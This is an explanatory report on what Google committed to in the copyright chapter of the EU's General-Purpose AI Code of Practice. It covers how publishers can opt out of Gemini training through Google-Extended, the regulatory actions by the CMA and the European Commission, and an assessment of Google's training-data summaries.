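# Google's copyright commitments under the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

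## What Google signed and what Kent Walker objected to

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of rules for providers, the companies that supply general-purpose AI models in the European Union. These models, such as Google's Gemini, can do many kinds of task and fit into many products. Independent experts drafted the Code to help providers comply with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Google said on 30 July 2025 that it would sign. In the same announcement, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned of "departures from EU copyright law" without explaining what these were. Anyone who wants to hold Google to its copyright promises needs to know what the copyright chapter requires and which parts of it Google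 may dispute.

### The law behind the copyright chapter

Training a model involves copying large amounts of text, images and other works, many of them under copyright. In the EU this copying needs the rightsholder's permission unless an exception covers it. The most important exception for AI companies is the text and data mining exception in Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive. *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (Quintais, 2025) describes it as a permission by default, under which anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for automated analysis unless the rightsholder has expressly reserved that use. For online content this reservation, commonly known as the opt-out, should be machine-readable so that crawlers can detect it. A common method is robots.txt, a file on a website that specifies which pages crawlers may fetch. Once a rightsholder has validly opted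 out, the exception no longer covers the copying, and the AI company needs a licence or some other legal basis. Some scholars doubt that training generative models counts as text and data mining at all, although the AI Act assumes that the exception can apply.

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act builds on this by requiring every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to have a policy to comply with EU copyright law, and in particular to identify and respect opt-outs. Article 53(1)(d) separately requires providers to publish a summary of the training content. Rightsholders enforce copyright in court, whereas the Commission enforces the AI Act through its AI Office and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As Quintais points out, a breach of the AI Act is not automatically a copyright infringement, and a publisher cannot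 sue under the Act, only complain to the AI Office.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, and the Commission will focus on checking that they follow it. Providers that don't sign must show compliance by other means, such as comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. However, the opening recital of the copyright chapter, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, states that "adherence to the Code does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright". Google could therefore keep every commitment in the chapter and still lose an infringement case. Breaking a commitment might also hurt it in court, since Quintais suggests that a judge could treat a failure to follow the Code's opt-out standards as a failure to respect the opt-out itself.

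The duties took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that date. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement powers, such as demanding information or recalling a model, followed on 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to make older models comply, because tools already on the market get two years, as Kroet reports in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*. In 2026 the EU's Digital Omnibus law postponed several other AI Act deadlines, but the National Law Review notes that the timetable for general-purpose AI models did not change. As of December 2026, the AI Office can therefore act on a Gemini model released after 2 August 2025, while Google still has some months to make an older one comply.

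### The five measures

The copyright chapter contains one commitment, to have and implement a copyright policy, and five measures for carrying it out. Signatories "commit" to most of the steps in those measures, but the Code only "encourages" the rest, and signatories can skip those without breaking it.

| Measure | Signatories commit to | Signatories are only encouraged to |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Copyright policy | Write, update and implement a policy for all their general-purpose AI models on the EU market, in a single document, and make named staff or units responsible for it | Publish a summary and keep it current |
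| 1.2 Lawful access | Respect paywalls and other technical barriers when crawling; leave out websites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial-scale infringers | – |
| 1.3 Opt-outs | Use crawlers that follow robots.txt; comply with other machine-readable opt-outs that meet the chapter's tests of standardisation or wide adoption; publish information about crawlers and offer automatic notice of changes | Help develop opt-out standards; if they run a search engine, make sure that an opt-out does not directly harm a site's indexing |
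| 1.4 Outputs | Build proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that reproduce training content unlawfully; prohibit infringing uses in their terms | – |
| 1.5 Complaints | Name a contact point; accept substantiated complaints from rightsholders and act on them diligently and within a reasonable time | – |

Two of the encouragements matter a good deal in Google's case. The Code only encourages Google to publish a summary of its copyright policy, so a publisher cannot insist on seeing one. A publisher that fears losing traffic from Google's search engine if it opts out of AI training can likewise point only to an encouragement.

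Measures 1.2 and 1.3 also leave a gap, because they cover only crawling that a signatory does itself or has others do on its behalf. If Google trained on a dataset that an unrelated organisation had already collected, neither measure would apply, although copyright law still would.

### Walker's reservations

Google's short post *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* opens with Kent Walker's hope that the Code "as applied" will give Europeans access to secure, first-rate AI tools as they become available. Walker put the possible gain to Europe's economy at 8%, or €1.4 trillion, a year by 2034. He said the final version came closer to Europe's economic goals than the early drafts had, but he remained concerned that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development and deployment in Europe. He named three worries: departures from EU copyright law, steps that slow approvals, and requirements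 that expose trade secrets. The post ends with a promise to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate and responsive" as AI changes.

None of this limits what Google signed. MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reports that the company signed without opting out of any measure. Meta refused to sign. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, must therefore show compliance on copyright in some other way. Signatories may withdraw at any time, but Google has not distanced itself from the Code. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, cited the 2025 signature with approval when the company joined a second EU code in July 2026.

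### What "departures from EU copyright law" could mean

The best clues are in Google's lobbying on the drafts. In February 2025, Walker told Politico that the Code was a "step in the wrong direction". *EU rules for advanced AI are step in wrong direction, Google says* (Haeck, 2025) reports the argument that some draft requirements, including those on copyright, went beyond the Code's proper scope, duplicated other rules or burdened the industry.

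A two-page paper from the same month, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, is more specific. It names no author, but an entry in Germany's register of lobbyists (the Lobbyregister), *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), shows that Google Germany GmbH sent it to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025. The paper concerns the second draft. On copyright, Google objected to "unworkable third-party opt-outs", unclear checks on datasets acquired from others, and provisions that might apply outside the EU. It wanted the duties on opt-outs and datasets limited to "reasonable efforts", and any effects outside the EU excluded. Google also objected to third-party risk assessments that could create bottlenecks and to disclosures that could reveal trade secrets. These objections are close to the other two worries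 in Walker's July post, so the copyright worry probably has the same origin.

Google got some of what it wanted. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Peukert and Castets-Renard introduced in March 2025, would have committed signatories to "reasonable efforts" to find out whether the crawlers behind a third-party dataset had followed robots.txt. The final text drops that measure, which is more than Google had requested. Google did not get what it wanted on opt-outs. The third draft called for "best efforts" to comply with machine-readable opt-outs other than robots.txt, while the final text commits signatories to comply, on the added condition that the method is technically implementable or a formal standard. The drafters also removed the words "reasonable efforts" from the commitment to exclude pirate websites.

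The core of the final chapter follows the directive. Lawful access and respect for opt-outs are conditions of Article 4, and the ban on getting round paywalls rests on an older copyright directive from 2001. *A planned code of practice would reinforce the EU's artificial intelligence copyright* (2025), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, favours fewer restrictions on training and calls the opt-out measure harmful, but it traces the measure to the directive and concludes that the directive needs revision.

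Other parts add duties that Article 4 does not contain, such as publishing details of crawlers and running a complaints desk. The exclusion of pirate websites applies to whole sites, so it could keep a crawler away from lawful material on them. Measure 1.4 is the largest addition, since Article 4 deals with copying for analysis and not with what a model later produces. Quintais, writing about the third draft, thought it unclear whether Article 53(1)(c) required any control of outputs.

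The drafters revised the measure on outputs several times. COMMUNIA (2025), an association that campaigns for the public domain, says that an early proposal would in effect have required filters on finished AI products, and that both AI companies and civil society groups attacked it. The second draft targeted models whose outputs were too similar to existing works, and the third targeted models that memorise them. The final measure is narrower than the early versions because it concerns unlawful reproduction of training content, but firmer than the third draft, which covered only models that infringe "repeatedly". Google may well have disliked the similarity test, but the drafters had dropped it by July 2025, so it cannot be what Walker was still objecting to.

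These additions are all promises about conduct, and the recitals leave copyright law unchanged, so "departures" is a strong word for them. It better fits the German paper's third complaint, about reach outside the EU. That problem comes from the AI Act, which Walker criticized together with the Code.

### Does the duty reach training done abroad?

The dispute centers on Recital 106 of the AI Act, an explanatory paragraph in the law's preamble. Under it, any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply with the copyright policy duty, wherever the copying for training took place. The aim is to stop companies gaining an advantage by training in countries with looser copyright rules.

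Supporters read this as a condition of market entry, meaning that a product sold in the EU must meet EU standards wherever the company made it. Some add that the copying is sufficiently linked to the EU because training is an essential step towards a model that Europeans will use.

Quintais rejects both arguments. Copyright is territorial, so the law of the country where copying happens applies to that copying. If a company trains a model in Japan and then offers it in Europe, a European court that accepted the case would apply Japanese law to the training, and would probably find no infringement. A recital is not binding and cannot create a rule that Article 53 lacks. Placing a finished model on the market is also a separate act from copying works to build it. Quintais also considers a compromise that would limit the duty to scraping websites on servers in the EU, but doubts it would work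 because content delivery networks keep copies of the same page in many countries.

Meta and Google helped to fund the research project behind this policy brief, and its conclusion favours both companies. Quintais declares academic independence and sets out the opposing case carefully, and he follows standard EU law in saying that recitals are not binding. But the argument is stronger on copyright than on the AI Act. The Act can set conditions for access to the EU market without changing who infringes copyright or where, and a policy on opt-outs could be one of those conditions. An Advocate General has since advised the EU's Court of Justice on training abroad, in *Like Company v Google Ireland*.

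The Code is unclear about crawling outside Europe. Measure 1.3 has no geographical limit, so as worded it commits Google to using crawlers that follow robots.txt wherever they run. But under the same chapter, signatories are also to check national law before any copyright-relevant act "in the territory of the relevant Member State", which supports the territorial reading. A publisher with evidence that Google ignored an opt-out while crawling from outside Europe would do better to complain under the Code than to rely on Article 4 in court.

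### The opposite complaint

Rightsholders thought the drafts conceded too much. In January 2025, *Generative AI code contradicts copyright law, industry says* (Kroet, 2025) reported that 15 European rightsholder organisations had criticised the text then under discussion. Two months later CEPIC, the picture agencies' association, called the third draft worse still, and considered a flawed Code worse than none. Its *From Bad to Worse* (2025) objects that checking a dataset supplier's website is not real due diligence, that robots.txt was never designed as a copyright tool, and that the phrase "best efforts" made opt-outs in a file's metadata unenforceable. CEPIC also reads the word "repeatedly" as permitting single infringements.

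Some of these complaints were overstated. CEPIC wrote that the draft had removed all transparency about opt-outs, but it still asked signatories to take reasonable measures to inform rightsholders about their crawlers. Several other complaints were sound, and the final text addresses some of them by removing "best efforts" and "repeatedly". However, it also drops the weak check on third-party datasets that rightsholders had criticised, and publishing a policy summary remains optional.

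### Google's position in 2026

On 25 June 2026, Walker introduced a fuller statement of Google's views in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026). Google's white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), is addressed to US policymakers but also covers copyright abroad. Google calls training on public web data a "transformative, non-expressive use" that fair use should protect in the United States and text and data mining exceptions should protect elsewhere. It also says responsible developers should let websites opt out through robots.txt, and cites its own Google-Extended control, which sites can block to keep their pages out of Gemini training.

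The paper's position on outputs is close to Measure 1.4. Google accepts technical safeguards against reproducing training works, but opposes filters that judge whether something is "too similar" to an earlier work, and prefers to remove infringing material after a complaint. This makes it less likely that Walker objected mainly to the final output measure.

Google presents letting websites opt out as responsible practice on top of a use that is already lawful. In the EU, Article 4 allows text and data mining only until the rightsholder validly opts out. American publishers object to having to opt out at all. Search Engine Journal's *Google Claims AI Training Is Fair Use In New Governance Paper* quotes a letter in which their trade body, Digital Content Next, told Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the web, that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime".

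## How to opt out of Gemini training, and what the opt-out does not cover

A website can keep its pages out of future Gemini training by adding two lines to its robots.txt file. According to Google, this does not lower the site's ranking in Google Search. But it does not remove the site from AI Overviews and AI Mode, the AI-written answers inside Google Search. Those have a separate control, which Google opened to all websites at the end of August 2026. A publisher that wants to stay in ordinary search results but out of Gemini training and the AI-written answers needs both the robots.txt lines and the separate control.

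### The procedure under Measure 1.3

Under Measure 1.3, Google's crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a publisher names a crawler and lists the parts of its site that are off limits to it. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, sets the file's format.

With Google, keeping the crawler out would cost most publishers too much. Google uses the same crawling system for search and for AI, so a site that shut out Googlebot, the crawler for Google Search, would lose its place in search results too. Google-Extended separates the two uses. It is not a crawler but a name that Google looks for in robots.txt, as Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Google-Extended*, describes. Googlebot fetches the page as usual, and the rule for Google-Extended then determines what Google may do with the copy. To opt out a whole site, the publisher adds:

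```
User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /
```

A rule can also cover single pages or directories, so a newspaper could offer Gemini its archive and withhold current reporting. Google generally keeps its copy of robots.txt for up to 24 hours, so a change may take a day to work. Google follows only the most specific group of rules that matches a name such as Google-Extended, so a publisher with a long robots.txt file should give Google-Extended its own group rather than rely on a general rule.

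Section 3.1 of Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the Gemini 3 Pro family, describes what the opt-out covers. It applies to training the Gemini models behind Gemini Apps (Google's AI assistant) and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform (its cloud service for developers). It also applies to grounding in both products, which means supplying web content to the model when a user asks a question. Google offers no way to refuse training but allow grounding, so a newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles has to let Google train on them.

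This scope is narrower than the promise in the Code. Google's copyright policy has to cover all the general-purpose AI models it places on the EU market, but section 3.1 mentions only Gemini models that power two products. It does not specify whether a block also covers Gemma, Google's family of downloadable models.

### One newspaper, three files

Suppose that a newspaper is choosing between three versions of its robots.txt file, and has changed no other Google setting.

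| The file blocks | Ranking in Google Search | Gemini training | Grounding in Gemini Apps | Search AI features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Normal | Allowed | Allowed | Included |
| Google-Extended | No effect | Refused for future models | Refused | Still included |
| Googlebot only | Google cannot read the pages, so they largely drop out of results | Not refused, although Googlebot collects no new copies | Little to draw on, because grounding uses the Search index | Little to draw on, because these features use pages that Googlebot collects |

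Blocking Googlebot, as in the last version, is a poor substitute for the opt-out. The newspaper gives up its search traffic without telling Google to keep its work out of training. A rule that names only Googlebot also does not stop Google's other crawlers, such as GoogleOther. A publisher that wants to leave Google altogether should block Google-Extended as well.

Google has described Google-Extended as separate from ranking since at least April 2025, when it rewrote the documentation after publishers complained that it was unclear. Search Engine Journal's *Google Updates Gemini/Vertex AI User Agent Documentation* reports Google's clarification that the control affects neither ranking nor inclusion in Search. Many publishers still do not block Google-Extended. Rijo cites a December 2025 count by the software company BuzzStream, which found that 46% of 100 leading British and American news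 sites blocked it and 62% blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

Hangcheng Zhao of Rutgers and Ron Berman of Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of weekly visits within six weeks, which is some reason for caution about opting out. But the study grouped Google-Extended with other companies' crawlers, so the loss is not evidence that Google penalises sites for opting out of Gemini training.

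### Four things the opt-out misses

A block does not remove pages from models already trained on them. Google told Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it could not feasibly remove content already added to its Search AI models, and the regulator did not require it to. For the Gemini 3 Pro family, Google gives a knowledge cut-off of January 2025, six months before it said it would sign the Code. A newspaper that first blocked Google-Extended after the signing was probably too late to keep its pages out of most of the data behind those models, although Google says it may update them later. Section 3.1 does not explain what happens to a page that Google copied before the block but has not yet used in training.

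**Copies elsewhere.** The newspaper's robots.txt file governs only its own site. If another site republishes an article, that site's robots.txt applies to the copy. Articles can also reach Google through datasets from unrelated organisations, which Measure 1.3 does not cover. According to Google's training summary, the Gemini 3 Pro family used both public datasets and private ones from third parties, but the summary does not name any. The *Financial Times*, the Guardian Media Group and others asked the CMA to stop Google from obtaining opted-out articles through open-source datasets. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the regulator declined because anyone can use such datasets, but it did forbid Google to get round an opt-out by other means, such as paying a third party to crawl the site.

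Rightsholders cannot edit robots.txt on sites they do not control. A photographer whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site, for example, can ask the newspaper to opt out or put a reservation in the image file's metadata. Google has committed to obey metadata only if the method meets the Code's tests of standardisation or wide adoption, so for now the photographer may depend on the newspaper.

Google-Extended does not keep a site's pages out of answers in AI Overviews and AI Mode, which Google treats as part of Search. Until 2026, a publisher could limit its appearance in those answers only with tools that also affected its ordinary search results. For example, the "nosnippet" instruction removes the preview text under a link, and "noindex" removes the page from Search.

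### Did Google train Search AI on opted-out pages?

Showing a page in an AI Overview is different from training the model that writes the overview. In May 2025, Eli Collins, a vice-president at the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, testified in the US trial over remedies for Google's search monopoly. He confirmed that Google's search division could train its AI on content from publishers that had opted out of AI training. According to a Google document shown in court, removing opted-out content had cut one body of training data from 160 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to 80 billion. If those figures are typical, Search could still train on the half of the material that publishers had withheld.

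Collins testified before Google signed the Code, but the practice seems to have continued afterwards. In January 2026 the CMA proposed new rules for Google that did not cover fine-tuning within Search (further training that adapts a model to a particular task). Many publishers objected, but Google opposed including fine-tuning, arguing that the same models help to rank pages and that losing the content would make them worse at judging relevance. In later talks Google confirmed that it "would be feasible" to keep pages that block Google-Extended out of further fine-tuning of the models used only for Search AI answers, which suggests that it was not yet doing so.

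By July 2026 Google had changed its public guidance. On its help page *Search generative AI control*, Google tells publishers to use Google-Extended if they want to limit training of the models that generate Search AI answers. Yet section 3.1 of the training summary, updated the same month, does not mention Search, and neither did the list of uses in Google's crawler documentation in September. On 24 November Google added a separate page explaining what Google-Extended covers. Google's guidance therefore now extends the opt-out to Search AI training, and since 3 December a British order has required Google to offer such a control.

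Whether the earlier practice broke the Code depends on the legal effect of blocking Google-Extended. Google could argue that it had committed to follow robots.txt instructions to its crawlers, and that Google-Extended was an extra tool whose limits it had set itself. A publisher could answer that a machine-readable refusal of AI training is an opt-out under EU copyright law, regardless of which uses Google said the tool covered. The publisher's argument is stronger where the refusal was general and Google knew of it, but a court would have to decide.

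### Staying in Search after opting out

Publishers have long worried that opting out of Google's AI would reduce their search traffic. Measure 1.3(5) only encourages Google not to let an opt-out from training directly harm a site's indexing. Google's assurance that Google-Extended has no effect on ranking follows this encouragement, but Google could withdraw the assurance without breaching the Code. The measure also concerns indexing, so it does not help a publisher that wants to leave AI Overviews and keep its ordinary links.

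Competition authorities have gone further than the Code, starting with France's, which fined Google €250 million in March 2024 for breaking commitments to news publishers. Among other failures, the authority found that Google had trained its chatbot Bard, the predecessor of Gemini, on publishers' content without telling them. Until 28 September 2023, it found, Google had also given them no technical means to refuse this without affecting how their content appeared in its other services. Google launched Google-Extended that day, and Google's *An update on web publisher controls* presented it as a way for sites to choose whether to help improve Bard.

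On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google abused its dominant position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without fair payment, and without letting publishers refuse that use and still appear in Search. In summer 2026 the Commission was still gathering evidence, and it gave publishers until 28 August to answer a questionnaire. This is a competition case, so its outcome will not settle whether Google has complied with the Code.

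Britain moved faster, and the CMA issued a binding order on 3 June 2026. It had gained the power to do so by designating Google in October 2025 as a company with "strategic market status" in search. The CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both training and grounding, inside Search and outside it. Google may not downrank or otherwise penalise publishers that do, a protection the Code only encourages. The order took effect on 3 December 2026, except that Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer control over single pages. It covers AI answers shown to people in the UK, but any website can benefit, including a French newspaper with British readers.

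Google said it supported the CMA's aims but objected to several details. It argued that control over single pages would require costly repeated crawling, but the CMA found no evidence of this. Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding in Gemini, arguing that publishers could then "free-ride" by taking the traffic from Gemini's citations while refusing the training that makes Gemini possible. The CMA did not require separate controls because it had seen no evidence that they were needed to address its concerns.

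While the CMA was still drafting the order, Google began building a new control for Search in Search Console, its free tool for website owners. On the day of the order, it started testing the control with a small group of British websites, as it announced in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. Every site is included by default. If the owner excludes a site, Google stops linking to it in Search AI features and stops using its pages to ground their answers, generally within a few days. Google says this does not affect ranking in the rest of Search. The setting also has no effect on training, so the newspaper in the example would still need to block Google-Extended.

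Google released the control worldwide on 31 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report & AI Control Live*). This answers part of the Commission's concern, because European publishers can now opt out and stay in Search, but it does not address payment. Some publishers also told the CMA that AI Overviews are too prominent for them to leave. The CMA has said it will work on further measures for a fair exchange of value if needed.

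Publishers can at least estimate what they would lose by leaving more accurately than before. In June, Google's reports on Search AI features showed only how often a site appeared. Google has since added data on clicks and click-through rates, Schwartz (2026) reported on 2 December in *Google Search Consolidated Its AI Documentation*.

### Other ways to opt out

The Code requires Google to obey an opt-out method other than robots.txt only if the method passes the Code's test. Unless the method is a formal standard, the test includes general agreement in EU-level talks. In December 2025 the Commission opened a consultation to identify methods that pass, with the aim of publishing a list. A method that fails can still be a valid opt-out under copyright law, since Measure 1.3 preserves a rightsholder's freedom to opt out in any appropriate manner. The publisher would then have to rely on copyright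 law and not on Google's promise.

On 30 October 2026, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would support a shared robots.txt instruction against AI training, drafted by an engineer at Anthropic. A site would address one rule to "__usage_ai-training" instead of listing every company's crawler. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reports that Microsoft will begin supporting it on 1 February 2027 and that Google intends to follow in early 2027. Until Google does, a newspaper that uses only the shared rule has not opted out of Gemini training.

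Once Google supports the rule, it plans to treat the rule as a block on Google-Extended unless the site has given a separate instruction for Google-Extended. A newspaper could then refuse every participating company except Google, or refuse only Google. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes a post by John Mueller of Google that calls the proposal consistent with the Code. The proposal also fits the Code's request that signatories help to develop opt-out standards. But it is still a draft, and compliance will remain voluntary except where the Code or the law requires it. *aipref update*, a post about the IETF's work on AI preferences, explains that such signals cannot force a crawler to comply.

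### Notice of changes

Google's *Changelog* for its crawler documentation meets much of what Measure 1.3 requires on crawler information and automatic notice. It lists each change with a date and a reason, and anyone can subscribe through a web feed, the method the Code gives as an example. Subscribers would have learned about Google's plan for the shared instruction on 30 October and the new Google-Extended page on 24 November.

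Google's public information about its crawlers is incomplete. On 23 November, Google added about a dozen crawlers and fetchers to its documentation and acknowledged that they were not new. Rightsholders could not have learned about them from the documentation before then. They include tools for calendars, analytics and image previews, and there is no sign that Google uses them to collect training data. The training summary also does not identify which crawlers gathered pages for Gemini. It links to Google's general list and describes the crawlers' purposes as building search indexes, "product specific crawls" and analysis.

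### What an outsider can check

A publisher's server logs show which Google crawlers visited, when, and which pages they fetched. Other software can pretend to be Googlebot, but the publisher can confirm a visit is genuine by comparing the visitor's IP address with the ranges Google publishes. If the real Googlebot fetches a page that robots.txt has blocked for more than a day, the publisher has good evidence for a complaint under Measure 1.3. Visits by Google-Agent are different because it browses the web at a user's request, and Google's statement that its common crawlers obey robots.txt covers only automatic crawling.

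The Search control is easier to test. After a site opts out, its appearances in Search Console's report on AI features should fall to zero within days. For Gemini Apps, a publisher can ask Gemini about a distinctive article and see whether the answer links to its site. An answer that contains the same facts without the link proves little, because the facts may have come from another source.

Publishers cannot tell from these checks whether Google left a page out of training. Google-Extended never appears in server logs, and Googlebot's visits look the same whether or not a site has blocked Google-Extended. A publisher can keep dated copies of its robots.txt file to prove that it opted out, but only Google's internal records could show that Google filtered the page from its training data. The AI Office can demand information from Google about its models, and the CMA receives regular compliance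 reports and can use formal powers to obtain evidence.

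## How to check the copyright policy, the training summary and the complaints route

Measure 1.1 requires Google to set out its copyright policy in a single document and to make particular staff or units responsible for it. Google does not have to publish that document, so outsiders have to rely on the summaries of training content that the AI Act requires Google to publish and on Google's replies to complaints. Google published its summaries late and named no dataset or website in them. Its complaints form is hard to find without already knowing that it exists.

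### The copyright policy

The Code encourages Google to publish a summary of its copyright policy but does not require it. Ideally, the summary would tell a publisher which opt-out methods Google obeys besides robots.txt, how its crawlers avoid pirate sites, and which unit is responsible for mistakes. Google mentions no such summary in its training summaries or on its help page for copyright complaints, but it would not be in breach even if it has published none elsewhere.

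Other Google documents are easy to mistake for the policy. The June 2026 white paper argues for a view of copyright law, and the crawler documentation explains individual controls, but neither assigns responsibility for compliance. A collection of help pages would not satisfy Measure 1.1, which calls for one document. The AI Office can check by demanding a copy of the policy, but a publisher can only ask for one, and Google may refuse.

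### When the training summaries were due

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires Google to publish the training summary, and Google would have to do so even if it had not signed the Code. A poor summary therefore breaches the Act, not the Code's copyright chapter. The summary can still be evidence of whether Google keeps its copyright commitments, because Google must describe in it where its training data came from and how it respected opt-outs.

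Google placed Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025. The law required a training summary at launch (datos.gob.es, the Spanish government's data portal, 2025), but Google dated the first version 2 July 2026, more than seven months later. Until then it had offered only a short description in the technical document released with the model. The think tank Open Future criticised this description in *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Tech Policy Press) listed Google, OpenAI and xAI among the companies that had still published no summary.

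Gemma 4's training summary was also late. The model reached the EU market in April 2026, but Google dated the summary 31 July, two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. Both delays had ended by the time the AI Office could act on them, so a fine for lateness alone is unlikely.

### What Google wrote in the summaries

Google keeps both summaries as PDF files on its Transparency Report site. Maynard notes in *EU AI Act training transparency* that there is no official register of such documents, so readers have to look on each company's website.

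Some answers are ticked boxes, and the ticks disappear when someone copies the text, so it is best to open the PDF itself. Park went through both files for a Korean developers' forum in *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026) and reports that Google ticked the highest size band for every medium: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Google also ticked "yes" for AI-generated data and for data from users of its own products.

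The written answers for Gemini 3 Pro are much less specific:

| Field | What the provider should give | What Google wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | A list, with names and links | They cover "educational, government, legal, and research sectors" and many media types and languages |
| Private datasets from third parties, other than licensed ones | Names, if publicly known | None is publicly known; subjects include educational materials, scientific reasoning and mathematics |
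| Crawlers | Names, purposes and period of collection | A link to Google's general list, broad purposes, and a knowledge cut-off of January 2025 |
| Most relevant domains | The top 10% of domains crawled | Publicly available websites in the same four sectors |
| User data | A general description of the services it came from | Google products and services, "such as user chats with Gemini Apps" |
| Opt-outs | Measures taken by the provider and, where relevant, by its data suppliers | Google honours robots.txt and offers Google-Extended; nothing about suppliers |
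| Illegal content | A general description of how the provider removes it | Filtering that may cover pornographic, violent or child abuse material; nothing about pirated works |

Google's answers on public datasets and domains fall furthest short. The template calls for names, but Google gave categories that would fit almost any large collection of web pages. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline", so an answer without the names gives less than the minimum. In Google's defence, the AI Act's preamble says that a summary should be comprehensive rather than technically detailed, and providers may protect trade secrets. The scope of the domain requirement also caused confusion, according to MLex's *EU's core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, but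 uncertainty about how many domains to list is a weak reason for listing none.

Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, part of an index of AI companies' openness, gives a possible reason for the omission. Under a question about public datasets, it states that detailed reporting "can bring security vulnerabilities". That argument is hard to apply to well-known datasets that other companies name. Most providers at least disclose that they used the Common Crawl web archive, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). A newspaper that knew which version a company had used could look for its own pages there. As of August 2026, however, no provider had listed the websites it crawled, so Google was no worse than its rivals in that respect.

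The answer on opt-outs is the most relevant to the Code. Measure 1.3 does not cover datasets from unrelated organisations, so a publisher has particular reason to ask whether those organisations respected the publisher's robots.txt file. The template has a place for that information, but Google left it out. The Gemma 4 summary also repeats the Gemini paragraph about Google-Extended word for word, without stating whether the control applies to Gemma.

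The summaries do not show whether Google complies with Measure 1.2, which requires it to keep its crawlers away from recognised pirate sites. Google lists several kinds of material that its filtering "may" remove, but the list does not include pirated books or films. Google may instead exclude the sites when crawling, but a rightsholder cannot confirm that from the summaries.

Film-makers and musicians also cannot tell whether Google trained on their YouTube uploads, because its only example of user data is chats with Gemini Apps and it does not mention YouTube.

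Park distinguishes between information Google withheld and information the template never required, such as the proportions in which a provider mixed its sources. *Google Defends AI Training As Fair Use In Governance Paper* (Southern, 2026) reported that Google's June white paper pointed to paid deals for specialised content. The template also does not require Google to name the publishers it pays, only to state whether it has licensing agreements and the types of media.

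### The Trinity College Dublin grades

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) presents a method for grading training summaries. Blankvoort and Pandit work at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, and Gahntz works at Mozilla. The method has a transparency scale, which measures whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a usefulness scale, which measures whether people can find the summary and understand it well enough to act on it. It includes 242 checks, 46 of which concern crawled data.

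The AI Accountability Lab now publishes grades online, from A+ to F. In early December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* gave both Google summaries a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness.

| Provider and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Amazon, Nova 2 Lite | C+ | C+ |
| **Google, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 4** | **C+** | **C** |
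| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | C | C |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |

Google's training summary is slightly better than those of most of its large rivals, but much smaller developers have published the best ones. These show that a provider can complete the template well, although a company that trains mainly on openly licensed material has less reason to hide its sources.

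For a publisher, the scores for individual sections matter more than the overall grade. The AI Accountability Lab's *Gemma 4* (2026) gives the section on public datasets 7% for transparency and 0% for usefulness, and the section on crawled data 60% and 40% respectively. The section on private datasets scores 100% for usefulness although Google named none, presumably because the template requires only the names of publicly known ones. These scores date from August, when Gemma 4 had a C on both scales. The lab has since raised the model's transparency grade. It found only minimal differences between Google's summaries for Gemma 4 and Gemini, so the scores are a fair guide to both.

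The grades measure the quality of the documents, so a company could get an A by describing poor practices very clearly. They do not measure how well Google respects copyright or show whether it has complied with the law.

### Which Google models lack a summary?

The lab also lists 46 models, 14 of them Google's, that it believes need a summary but for which it found none. It calls this analysis preliminary, and the Google part needs some correction.

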